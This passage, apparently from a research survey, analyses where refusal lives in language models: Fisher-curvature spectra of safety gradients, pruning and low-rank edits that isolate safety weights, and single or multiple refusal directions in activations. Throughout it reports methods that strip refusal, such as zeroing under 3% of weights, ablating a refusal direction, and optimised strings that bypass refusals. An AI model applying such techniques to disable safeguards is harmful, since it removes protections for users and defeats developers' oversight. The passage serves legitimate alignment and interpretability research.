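This matters for the comparison by Guo and colleagues because their two tasks differ in the answers as well as in the prompts. A hundred refusals written by one model are likely to share phrasing, whereas a hundred science questions have a wide range of answers. Chen and colleagues ran a better-matched control on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They compared harmful prompts with refusals, harmless prompts with the same pool of refusals, and the same harmless prompts with helpful answers. Each group had 200 gradients. The table gives the share of the total squared singular values (equivalent to the Fisher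 eigenvalues here) in the top ten directions, before and after subtracting the group's average gradient:

| Prompts and answers | Top-ten share | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refusals | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Harmless, refusals | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Harmless, helpful answers | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Switching the answers from helpful to refusing on the same harmless prompts raises the share from 0.29 to 0.57, which is more than half of the gap between ordinary answers and real refusals. So a large part of the concentration comes from the refusal text.

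The second column shows that the text can't be the whole explanation. Subtracting the average gradient removes whatever all the examples in a group share. The gradients for refusing harmless prompts are then only slightly more concentrated than those for answering them, but the gradients for refusing harmful prompts are still far more concentrated. Something about combining a harmful prompt with a refusal keeps these gradients within a few directions. This may be because the harmful prompts resemble one another more than the harmless ones do, which this control does not rule out.

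A direction that comes from stock phrases can still be useful to an attacker. If a model nearly always starts its refusals with "I'm sorry", making that opening less likely may be enough to break many of them. A spectrum built on one set of target answers cannot show whether the model would then refuse in another way. Shared wording would produce a difference in the first eigenvalue, which is where the difference appears in the figures from Guo and colleagues. Pairing science questions with the same refusals would show how much of the 0.491 remains.

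### Fixed answers and sampled answers

The Fisher matrix is defined using replies sampled from the model. Guo and colleagues used fixed target answers instead, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix. In their appendix, they derive the theory for sampled replies and describe the fixed-answer version as a proxy.

*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) points out that the name "empirical Fisher" is misleading, because the matrix is not a sample estimate of the true Fisher. The two agree only if the model's distribution of answers matches the distribution the targets came from. When a flexible model fits all its training targets, the empirical matrix goes to zero, while the true matrix approaches the curvature of the loss.

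A model with only two possible replies shows the difference. Suppose it either refuses or complies, and a single number z, the logit, sets the probability of refusal at p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). As z rises, the log-probability of refusing rises at a rate of 1 − p, and the log-probability of complying falls at a rate of p. With refusal as the fixed target, the empirical value is (1 − p)². The true value averages both squared rates, weighted by how often the model gives each reply:

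p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

When p is 0.5, both values are 0.25. When p is 0.99, the empirical value falls 2,500-fold to 0.0001, while the true value falls about 25-fold to 0.0099. Almost all of the remaining true value comes from the 1% of samples in which the model complies, which fixed refusal targets leave out.

Guo and colleagues gave the model extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. This lowered the attack success rate from 6.2% to zero and the largest eigenvalue of the safety matrix by roughly a hundredfold in most layers. They conclude that alignment makes the safety geometry flatter.

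In the two-reply model, a hundredfold drop in the empirical value means that 1 − p has shrunk by a factor of ten. If the probability of refusal went from p₀ to p₁, the true value has fallen by a factor of 10 × p₀/p₁, which is always less than ten:

- From 0.9 to 0.99, it falls about ninefold.
- From 0.5 to 0.95, it falls about fivefold.
- From 0.1 to 0.91, it falls by only about 10%.

A better fit to the targets could therefore explain the entire measured flattening, even if the true curvature fell much less. A large effect of this kind is likely because the 100 harmful requests came from the dataset that Guo and colleagues used for the extra training, and the model went through its training data five times. The model already refused most harmful requests beforehand, but in its own words, so the training also taught it how GPT-4o phrases a refusal. Successful training normally shrinks the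 gradients on those phrases. *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2024) notes that a smaller gradient generally indicates a better-trained example. Conversely, the curvature would appear to rise whenever later training makes the target refusals less likely.

The example is too simple to rule out real flattening. It holds fixed how strongly the weights move the logit, but safety training may well reduce that too, which would lower both matrices equally. Real replies also have many tokens. Still, we can't separate these causes using the published hundredfold figure. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one reply per prompt from the model itself gives an unbiased estimate of the true matrix using the same number of gradients. Repeating the measurement that way, on harmful prompts outside the training data, would be a useful test and take fairly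 little compute.

The choice of matrix may matter less for finding the important weights than for measuring how sensitive they are. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) tested several versions of the Fisher matrix in a method that protects important weights while a network learns new tasks. The method uses only the matrix's diagonal, which has one value per weight. On a series of image tasks, accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher values, 83.8% with sampled labels and 83.3% with the empirical values, compared with 69.5% without protection. However, van de Ven tuned the strength of the protection separately for each version. This compensates for errors in overall scale, which would go uncorrected in a claim that curvature fell a hundredfold.

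### Rewording and refusing

Sampling replies would still count rewording a refusal as a change, the problem described earlier. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) derives a formula that makes this precise. Each position in a reply contributes to a weight's Fisher value the variance of the weight's effects on the logits of the possible next tokens, with likely tokens counting for more. If the weight raises the logits of all the likely tokens equally, the contribution is almost zero.

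Suppose a model starts its reply with each of two refusal phrases 49.5% of the time and with a compliant phrase 1% of the time. A change that raises only the logit of the first refusal phrase has a Fisher value of 0.25. A change that raises the logits of both refusal phrases equally, which shifts the balance between refusing and complying, has a Fisher value of 0.0099. So the direction that swaps one refusal for another is about 25 times stiffer than the one that controls whether the model refuses.

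The stiffest direction on harmful prompts may therefore have little to do with safety, particularly in a model that refuses almost every time. To avoid this problem, a researcher could sort replies into refusals and everything else, then measure how the total probability of refusing depends on the weights. Guo and colleagues computed each gradient for their refusal spectra from the probability of one exact text, so the spectra do not make that separation.

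### Other measurements, and the gap for honesty and deference

Other estimates for refusal also have steep spectra. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) reports that, for text relevant to alignment, the top 32 eigenvectors of an empirical Fisher matrix account for over 85% of the total in most blocks. The leading eigenvectors were also stable in the middle and later layers (average cosine similarity above 0.95), so it is less likely that a few odd examples produced them. Springer and colleagues also found a steep decay, using 100 safe replies.

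Averaging gradients could have inflated the *AlignGuard-LoRA* figure of 85% in 32 directions. *AlignGuard-LoRA* used gradients from small batches of examples, and if it averaged them within each batch before forming the matrix, the differences between examples would partly cancel. If gradients from single examples had a cosine of 0.37 with each other, averages of ten would have a cosine of about 0.85. Van de Ven notes that popular libraries for continual learning average gradients in this way. Without a control task, it is also hard to know whether 85% in 32 directions is unusually high or normal for any behaviour.

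No published work appears to measure how sharply honesty or deference depends on the weights. The closest work on deference is *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), which analyses the principal components of sycophancy. It finds that sycophancy is usually more concentrated in the model's activations than in a space built from contributions to those activations. This is evidence about activations and does not measure weight curvature.

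Computation is probably not the main obstacle. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) describes earlier work that estimated curvature spectra for models with 10 to 70 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues used sampled replies to mathematics problems to estimate true Fisher values for every weight of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The 1% of weights with the highest values included 47% of the weights with the largest training gradients, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

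Choosing target answers would take as much care as it does for refusal. Replies that give in to a user often start with a phrase such as "You're right", so they would probably look concentrated for the same reason that refusals do. A suitable control would pair the same replies with users who are right. Lies have no standard opening, and a lie may differ from the truth by a single word. Honesty could therefore show a flatter spectrum than refusal because its answers vary more in wording, even if the two behaviours depended on equally few directions.

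## Whether safety has weight directions of its own

The curvature measurements for refusal do not show whether its weight directions also serve other abilities. Researchers have tested this in two ways, by deleting weights from a trained model and by filtering the changes training makes to the weights. The best-known results of the two approaches seem to contradict each other.

### Deleting refusal and sparing other abilities

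Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two sizes of Llama-2-Chat for weights that matter for refusing and for little else. They scored every weight on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals, and again on 128 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. The score, |w · ∂L/∂w|, estimates how much the loss L would change if the weight w were set to zero. They then set to zero the weights that scored highest on the harmful requests, except those that also scored high on the ordinary instructions.

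Zeroing fewer than 3% of the weights this way raised the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate to close to 100%. Average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. Three of the tests offer two options and three offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. A fall from 58% to 50% would therefore remove roughly two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

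A second method did less damage to accuracy. For each weight matrix, Wei and colleagues found the output patterns that were largest on refusals, subtracted the part that overlapped with the main output patterns for ordinary answers, and deleted the remainder from the matrix. With six safety patterns (out of 4,096) and 96 protected ones, the attack success rate rose from zero to 71% in normal use, while accuracy stayed at 58%. The success rate reached 97% when prompts ended in an adversarial string of characters, and 91% when the attacker drew five replies and needed only one to succeed.

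Without the subtraction, deleting the top safety weights also destroyed refusal, but accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Deleting only the most important output direction for refusal lowered accuracy to 38%. So the directions that matter most for refusal also support nearly everything else the model does, and the separable part of refusal lies among the less important directions.

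These figures are limited evidence about safety as a whole. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase, so garbled text would count as a success. They also located the weights about as well using only the opening words of each refusal, such as "I am sorry", as using full refusals. The method may therefore find the weights that produce stock openings. Those openings were also a possible source of the concentrated spectra in the previous section.

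Wei and colleagues then tested whether freezing the important weights would protect refusal while the model trained on ordinary instructions. After ten examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights cut the attack success rate from 53% to 23%. After 100 examples, it cut the rate only from 94% to 89%. Deleting a small set of weights is enough to break refusal, but changing other weights can also break it.

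### Whether different prompts lead to the same weights

If the isolated weights are a fixed part of the model, different sets of harmful prompts should lead to the same ones. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this for four methods, including the weight scores from Wei and colleagues. They ran each method on ten datasets, then divided the number of weights that all ten runs selected by the number that any run selected. For the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, this overlap was 0.29. It fell to 0.18 after they removed the top 2% of weights for ordinary instructions. They conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region.

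A ten-way overlap is a strict measure, though. If every run selects the same core of weights plus some others that no other run selects, an overlap of 0.29 means that the core makes up 80% of each selection. If the other weights mostly recur from run to run, the core could be as small as 31%. For an overlap of 0.18, the range is 20% to 69%. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost no weights in common, so the methods are finding a real set of weights, though exactly which weights they select depends on the prompts.

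The weights identified seem to depend partly on the kind of harm. When Li and colleagues built each dataset from a single category, such as drugs or cybercrime, categories with more similar prompts produced more similar sets of weights (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77 for the weight-level scores).

The location of safety-relevant neurons also depends on training. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method that gradually removes a model's most important safety neurons during further training, so that other neurons take over their role. Attacks that delete a sparse set of neurons then stop working. Deleting neurons can also make a model safer. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that two small R1 reasoning models became safer when neurons tied to reasoning were deleted, whereas deleting a random 20% of neurons made no difference. Some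 of the neurons those models use for reasoning apparently work against refusal.

### Filtering the changes that training makes

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for safety in the weight changes between versions of a model. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the developer's aligned version. They also made their own safety-tuned versions by training base models only on safe replies.

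Singular value decomposition splits the change in each weight matrix into patterns, ranked by size. If the columns of U are the leading k output patterns, two projections divide any later update Δ into parts:

PΔ = UUᵀΔ and P⊥Δ = Δ − UUᵀΔ

The projection keeps the part of the update's effect on a layer's output that lies along the leading patterns, and the complement keeps the rest. If the only leading pattern is (1, 0) and an update shifts the output by (3, 4), the projection gives (3, 0) and the complement gives (0, 4). As controls, Ponkshe and colleagues repeated each test with k patterns drawn at random from the same decomposition, and with the leading patterns of a random matrix.

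In the first experiment, they fine-tuned each model on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful replies, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the leading patterns. A quarter of the patterns held about a quarter of each update's squared size, the same as random patterns did. Safety directions should have held a larger share of the harmful update than of the maths update.

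That quarter still had more effect on behaviour than a random quarter. Ponkshe and colleagues measured usefulness as accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and had a language model rate the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5. Converting their scores for the aligned models into shares of the full update's effect gives the following, with the two random controls averaged:

| Model | Maths gain kept, leading quarter | Maths gain kept, random quarter | Harm kept, leading quarter | Harm kept, random quarter |
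|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 15% | 39% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 15% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful training alike, and so reflect learning in general. The two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the three larger models, the leading directions clearly amplified harm, but their advantage for maths was small or absent. Maths training improved those three models by only 7 to 11 points, so a one-point error in accuracy shifts the share of that improvement by 9 to 14 percentage points. These figures are too noisy to show whether the leading directions amplify harmful training more than useful training or amplify both equally.

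A quarter of the patterns is also too many to call a few, since it amounts to about 1,000 per matrix in Llama-2 7B. Keeping only the leading 1%, about 40 patterns, raised the harm score from 1.74 to 1.81, while the full harmful update raised it to 3.41.

In a second experiment, closer to what a defender would want, Ponkshe and colleagues trained the models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful replies, then removed the leading patterns from the update. As they removed more patterns, harm and maths accuracy fell together. Removing the leading patterns lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, but reduced harm at about the same rate, so targeting them was worse than choosing at random.

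Several checks support these results. Scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed in the two models tested, so a general loss of ability does not explain the changes in harm. The models also did not start refusing harmless prompts. The pattern held when Llama-3.2 1B was aligned with a different training method. No single layer of Qwen-2.5 1.5B separated harm from usefulness.

### Comparing updates with one another

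Safety directions might still exist outside the leading patterns of the alignment update. In a third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates directly. For two updates, they took just enough output patterns to cover a chosen share of each one's squared size, and stored them as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂. The overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of patterns and the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. With one pattern each, it is the squared cosine of the angle between them. Two random sets of 100 patterns in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 0.024.

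All pairs of weight updates overlapped more than chance, and the maths and harmful updates overlapped the most. If alignment and harmful training pushed in opposite ways along the same safety directions, their updates should have overlapped the most. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) also points to a common set of directions for learning, because a few components account for much of the variation among 500 versions of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on different tasks.

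A simpler explanation for the large overlap between maths and harm is that both updates began from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, whereas the alignment update began from the base model and came from a developer's much longer training. These differences cannot explain the result for the safety-tuned models, where the maths update overlapped most with the safety update. But those models were not very safe. The safety-tuned Llama-2 7B had a harm score of 3.54, against 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's aligned version, so its weight changes may contain little that is specific to safety.

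In a fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations. They ran 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and recorded the activations at the last generated token. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the maths prompts. The researchers see no evidence here of a distinct safety subspace.

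Overlap above chance is weak evidence here, because random subspaces are the wrong comparison. *DecodeShare* (2026) explains that activations vary far more along some directions than others, so any subspace that different tasks share will tend to hold much of the activations' total squared size. A refusal direction that accounts for 1% of that total could lie entirely outside the subspace that holds 95% of it, and the overlap score would miss it. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along such a direction can strongly affect refusal in a given model, but they dispute that a stable subspace encodes only safety.

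### Why the results mostly agree

The leading patterns in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments resemble the top safety weights that Wei and colleagues deleted before adding the subtraction step, in that both also served general ability. Wei and colleagues separated safety from general ability cleanly only by excluding what the model needed for ordinary answers. Ponkshe and colleagues did not try this, and they acknowledge that safety directions may exist that the alignment update alone cannot reveal.

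A weight direction pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and their projections, UUᵀ, also act only on the output pattern. Suppose one update adds an output pattern u when harmful requests arrive, and another adds the same u when maths problems arrive. If the two input patterns are perpendicular, so are the updates, yet their overlap score is 1, the maximum. A filter based on inputs could separate them. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses such a filter to block updates that would shift activations on harmful prompts. With the filter, the harmful score after fine-tuning was 3.6% instead of 52%, and accuracy on the new task was 28.0% instead of 28.6%.

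The size of a weight change is also different from the stiffness of its direction. In the two-weight model from the first section, with eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, suppose training moves the weights by 0.1 along the stiff direction and by 1 along the sloppy one. Ranking by size puts the sloppy direction first, although the move along the stiff one changes the output a hundred times more (0.5 nats against 0.005). Guo and colleagues instead define their safety subspace by curvature, so the predicted loss of refusal depends on how stiff its directions are and how far fine-tuning moves along them. *SafeAnchor* (2026) takes a similar approach for LoRA weights and reports a sharply decaying spectrum, which supports concentration but does not test separability.

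The experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues are therefore evidence mainly against separability, and only for the largest output patterns. They are not evidence against concentration, because there may be only a few very stiff directions even if the largest changes are spread out. If anything, they support sensitivity, since the leading quarter of patterns changed behaviour more than a random quarter did.

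### What stiff directions do in general

A direction could be stiff for refusal simply because it is stiff for everything. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied what high- and low-curvature directions do in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They approximated the Fisher matrix of each weight matrix as

F ≈ G ⊗ A

where A is the average of aaᵀ over the layer's inputs a, and G is the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g at its outputs. Each eigenvector then pairs one input pattern with one output pattern, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. They estimated both averages from about 20 million tokens of general text.

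In three late layers, they kept the stiffest components, up to 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest from two of the three feed-forward matrices. The model had been able to recite 99.9% of a set of passages from its training data word for word, and afterwards it could recite 3.4%. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
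| Questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |

On one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The edit also harmed recall of rare facts more than recall of common ones.

Averaging explains why memorised text ends up at the sloppy end. A direction with a curvature of 1 on each of 10,000 texts averages 1. A direction with a curvature of 100 on one memorised text and zero on the others averages 0.01, so it looks sloppy in the sample as a whole even though it is very stiff for that one text. *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same ordering in another type of generative network.

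Merullo and colleagues are cautious about the cause because low-curvature directions might hold precise mechanisms for tasks such as arithmetic rather than memorised answers, and because their curvature estimates are least reliable where curvature is lowest.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the test on networks small enough for them to compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise, whose labels it could only memorise. Keeping about 45 of the stiffest directions in the first layer preserved nearly all its accuracy on photographs but less than 30% on the noise. In the last layer, the same procedure did not separate the two at all.

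Bernstein and colleagues also calculated the share of images that contributed to each direction. In the first layer, this share was about ten times larger for the stiffest directions than for the sloppiest. But which directions were stiffest depended on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. In a classifier trained with 10% wrong labels, the stiffest directions favoured the true task when the matrix was computed on correctly labelled images. When the mislabelled images were included, the stiffest directions across the whole network mixed the true task with the memorised errors.

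So stiff directions are the ones that many examples in the sample share. A direction used only for refusing would look sloppy on general text, where refusals are presumably rare, but on a hundred harmful prompts it could be among the stiffest, alongside directions that the model needs to write any sentence. Curvature can also differ between tasks. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) uses curvature to keep the weight changes for different tasks from interfering in a vision model.

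Finding directions that belong to refusal means comparing two Fisher matrices along the same direction d:

dᵀF_refusal d / dᵀF_general d

Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for both refusal and general text, and another has 10 for refusal and 0.01 for general text. The first direction ranks higher by refusal curvature, but its ratio of refusal to general-text curvature is only 1, compared with 1,000 for the second. A step of 0.3 along the second direction changes refusals by 0.45 nats and general text by 0.00045 nats. The subtraction step in Wei and colleagues' method roughly searches for directions with a high ratio, which may be why it succeeded where the leading directions failed.

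The eigenvalues that Guo and colleagues report for refusal and for science questions are not enough to calculate this ratio, because two matrices can have the same eigenvalues in completely different directions. The ratio would also depend on the choice of general text. A direction that seems exclusive to refusal when compared with maths problems might also let the model tell a user that they are wrong.

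## How many directions carry refusal in the activations

Research on activations began with the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Later studies found several directions that control refusal in the same model. These directions may act through separate mechanisms or the same one.

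### Adding the direction and removing it

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at every layer, on the tokens that the chat format places between the user's instruction and the reply. For each layer and position, they averaged the activations over each set of instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

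This gave many candidate directions per model. The researchers tested each one on a separate set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

The first test adds r to the activations on a harmless request, at the layer r came from. If the model now refuses, the direction is enough to cause refusal. The second test is directional ablation, which removes the component of the activations along r:

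x → x − r̂(r̂·x)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If the model stops refusing harmful requests, refusal depended on that component. Ablation acts on every token and at every layer.

Suppose the activations average 12 along r̂ on harmful requests and 2 on harmless ones. Then r has length 10, and adding it moves the harmless average to 12. Ablation sets both averages to zero, so it moves the harmful average by 12, more than the 10 that separates the two.

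Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Ablating r sharply reduced these refusals and led the models to give unsafe answers. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases, but also used a classifier to check whether the replies were harmful, so garbled text would not have counted as a successful attack on both measures.

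This is strong evidence that removing one direction is enough to break refusal in these models, but it doesn't show that only one direction would work. The result may also hold less well for models that reason in writing before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that in one such model the written reasoning carries part of the refusal, which makes steering less effective unless the reasoning changes too.

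### Several directions in the same model

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of taking the difference of two averages. They looked for directions that pass both tests above and whose removal barely changes the replies to harmless requests, as measured by KL divergence.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for regions of directions that control refusal, which they call cones. A cone consists of several perpendicular directions and all their mixtures with non-negative weights, and every mixture has to control refusal. They excluded negative weights because these could work against refusal. They tested 256 directions drawn at random from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they examined. The weakest directions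 in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, especially in smaller models. For Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions.

A model with only one refusal mechanism could still have a five-dimensional cone of directions that induce refusal. Suppose refusal depends only on how far the activations extend along a single direction w. Pushing the activations in another direction moves them along w by the length of the push times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.45 with w, and every non-negative mixture of them has at least that cosine. Each of the five would therefore induce refusal as well as w does, given a push about 2.2 times as long.

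Ablation is a stricter test than steering, because ablating a direction whose cosine with w is c removes only c² of the component along w, ignoring everything else in the activations. For a cosine of 0.45, that is about a fifth, which may be too little to stop a refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues measured their cones by ablation, so the cones are better evidence for several components than steering alone would be. However, this calculation covers one layer, and ablating at every layer could remove more than a fifth.

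Two perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers may convert one into the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of averages, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a direction for a compliant persona suppresses refusal although it is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosines of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model).

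Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one does not change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. They searched for directions that were as close as possible to independent of the difference of averages and of every direction already found. Several of these directions broke refusal more often than random ones did, though later ones tended to be weaker.

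In Gemma 2 2B, refusal broke more often with each additional direction ablated, and ablating four of them worked better than ablating the difference of averages. Ablating several differences of averages from different layers brought no such gain. Refusal in this model therefore seems to have several components that are at least partly separate. Prompts can also affect these components. Strings of text optimised to weaken the first independent direction got past the model's refusals 36% of the time.

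Still, Wollschläger and colleagues used the same target replies to search for every direction, and they produced those replies by intervening along the difference of averages. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Their definition of independence also concerns how strongly the activations express each direction, so two independent directions could still contribute to the same decision later in the network.

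### Eleven kinds of refusal

If refusal has several components, different reasons for refusing might involve different ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt. Some kinds, such as those involving hate speech or help with crime, called for refusal on safety grounds. Others were unclear, asked for something beyond the model's abilities, or treated the model as a person, and one kind sounded dangerous but was harmless. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, with a few pairs close to perpendicular.

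Despite these differences, steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, raising refusal rates both for prompts that called for refusal and for benign ones. The test set had 100 prompts of each kind, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each. With the direction for safety refusals, for example, Llama 3 8B refused 99% of the prompts that called for refusal and 100% of the benign ones. With the direction for prompts that treat the model as a person, it refused 88% and 85%. No direction much improved the models' accuracy in refusing the first kind of prompt and answering the second, which stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% across all three models.

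At these strengths most of the models refuse nearly everything, so the directions would look alike even if they differed. Joad and colleagues also tried lower strengths and report the same trade-off, though some directions for non-safety refusals took effect more gradually. The wording of the refusals varied by direction. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while others produced moral judgements or reminders that the model is not human.

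Ablation brought out larger differences. Joad and colleagues removed each of 11 directions in turn, and then one computed from a mixture of all the kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of refused prompts that the model went on to answer:

| Model | Median single direction | Best single direction | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 6.5% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
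| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3% | 14.1% | 81.1% |

A simple calculation shows how steering can look uniform while ablation does not. Suppose each of the 11 directions combines a shared component with a separate one, and all these components are perpendicular. If any two directions have a cosine of 0.5, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared component. Averaging the 11 directions largely cancels the separate components and raises that cosine to 0.96. Pushing along a single direction is about three-quarters as effective as pushing along the average, and a longer push makes up the difference. But ablating a single direction removes only half of the shared component, while ablating the average removes 92%. If half the usual signal is enough for a refusal, the model still refuses after the first ablation but not after the second.

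Joad and colleagues found evidence of a shared component using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. A small core of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, while many others appeared in only one or two kinds. Steering with the ten features most associated with any one kind raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, much as steering with the original directions had.

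Ablating the direction for safety refusals led to answers on only 2% to 14% of the refused prompts. This is hard to explain, because Joad and colleagues also write that ablating it made safety refusals collapse. Arditi and colleagues, who used a direction closer to this one than to the others, found the same for two of these three models. The test pool includes refusals unrelated to safety, and some of those survive, but that hardly seems enough to account for the 2% in Gemma. The advantage of the mixed direction may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

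### Counting directions by what they control

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably, rather than how many carry it. They added and ablated sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For safety refusals, one direction worked nearly as well as five. Different ways of computing that one direction gave distinct directions that worked about equally well.

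*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives another example, with one direction taken from a classifier trained to separate refusals from wrong answers and another from a single sparse-autoencoder feature. The two directions change the model's internal features in different ways, but their effects on its behaviour are indistinguishable.

Wang and colleagues got a very different result when they instructed models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Even five directions did not control these refusals reliably. Ablation had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent. Removing the directions for safety refusals barely reduced the instructed refusals either, so those directions evidently do not control refusal in general.

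The failure of five directions is weaker evidence that instructed refusal is complex. Wang and colleagues computed the safety directions from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model replied, but computed the others from activations at the end of a finished refusal or answer. These later activations may reflect the text just written more than the decision to refuse. Repeating the test with both sets of directions computed from activations at the end of the prompt would show whether the difference is real.

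Safety refusals can involve many directions in the activations and still have a single control. Several components of the activations feed a decision with essentially two outcomes, refuse or comply, and a push along any of them can change the outcome. The number of directions that can induce refusal therefore overstates the number of separate controls. Even if removing one direction breaks refusal, that direction may combine several components.

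### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

In the experiments by Arditi and colleagues, the harmful requests were nearly always the ones the model refused, so the difference of averages could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused.

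One study of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 found that the activations reflected whether a request was harmful at the last token of the request, and whether the model would refuse it at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply. When the model went on to accept a harmful request, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first point and those for accepted harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

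Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell the directions apart by refusals alone. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

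The example about making a bomb is more revealing. When asked whether making a bomb could cause harm, the model answered "Certainly" without steering and "No" with the refusal direction added. A direction that represented danger should not have changed the answer, so this one seems to promote negative replies whatever the question.

The distinction also helps explain some jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, caught 17.8%. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that builds on this by coupling the two directions.

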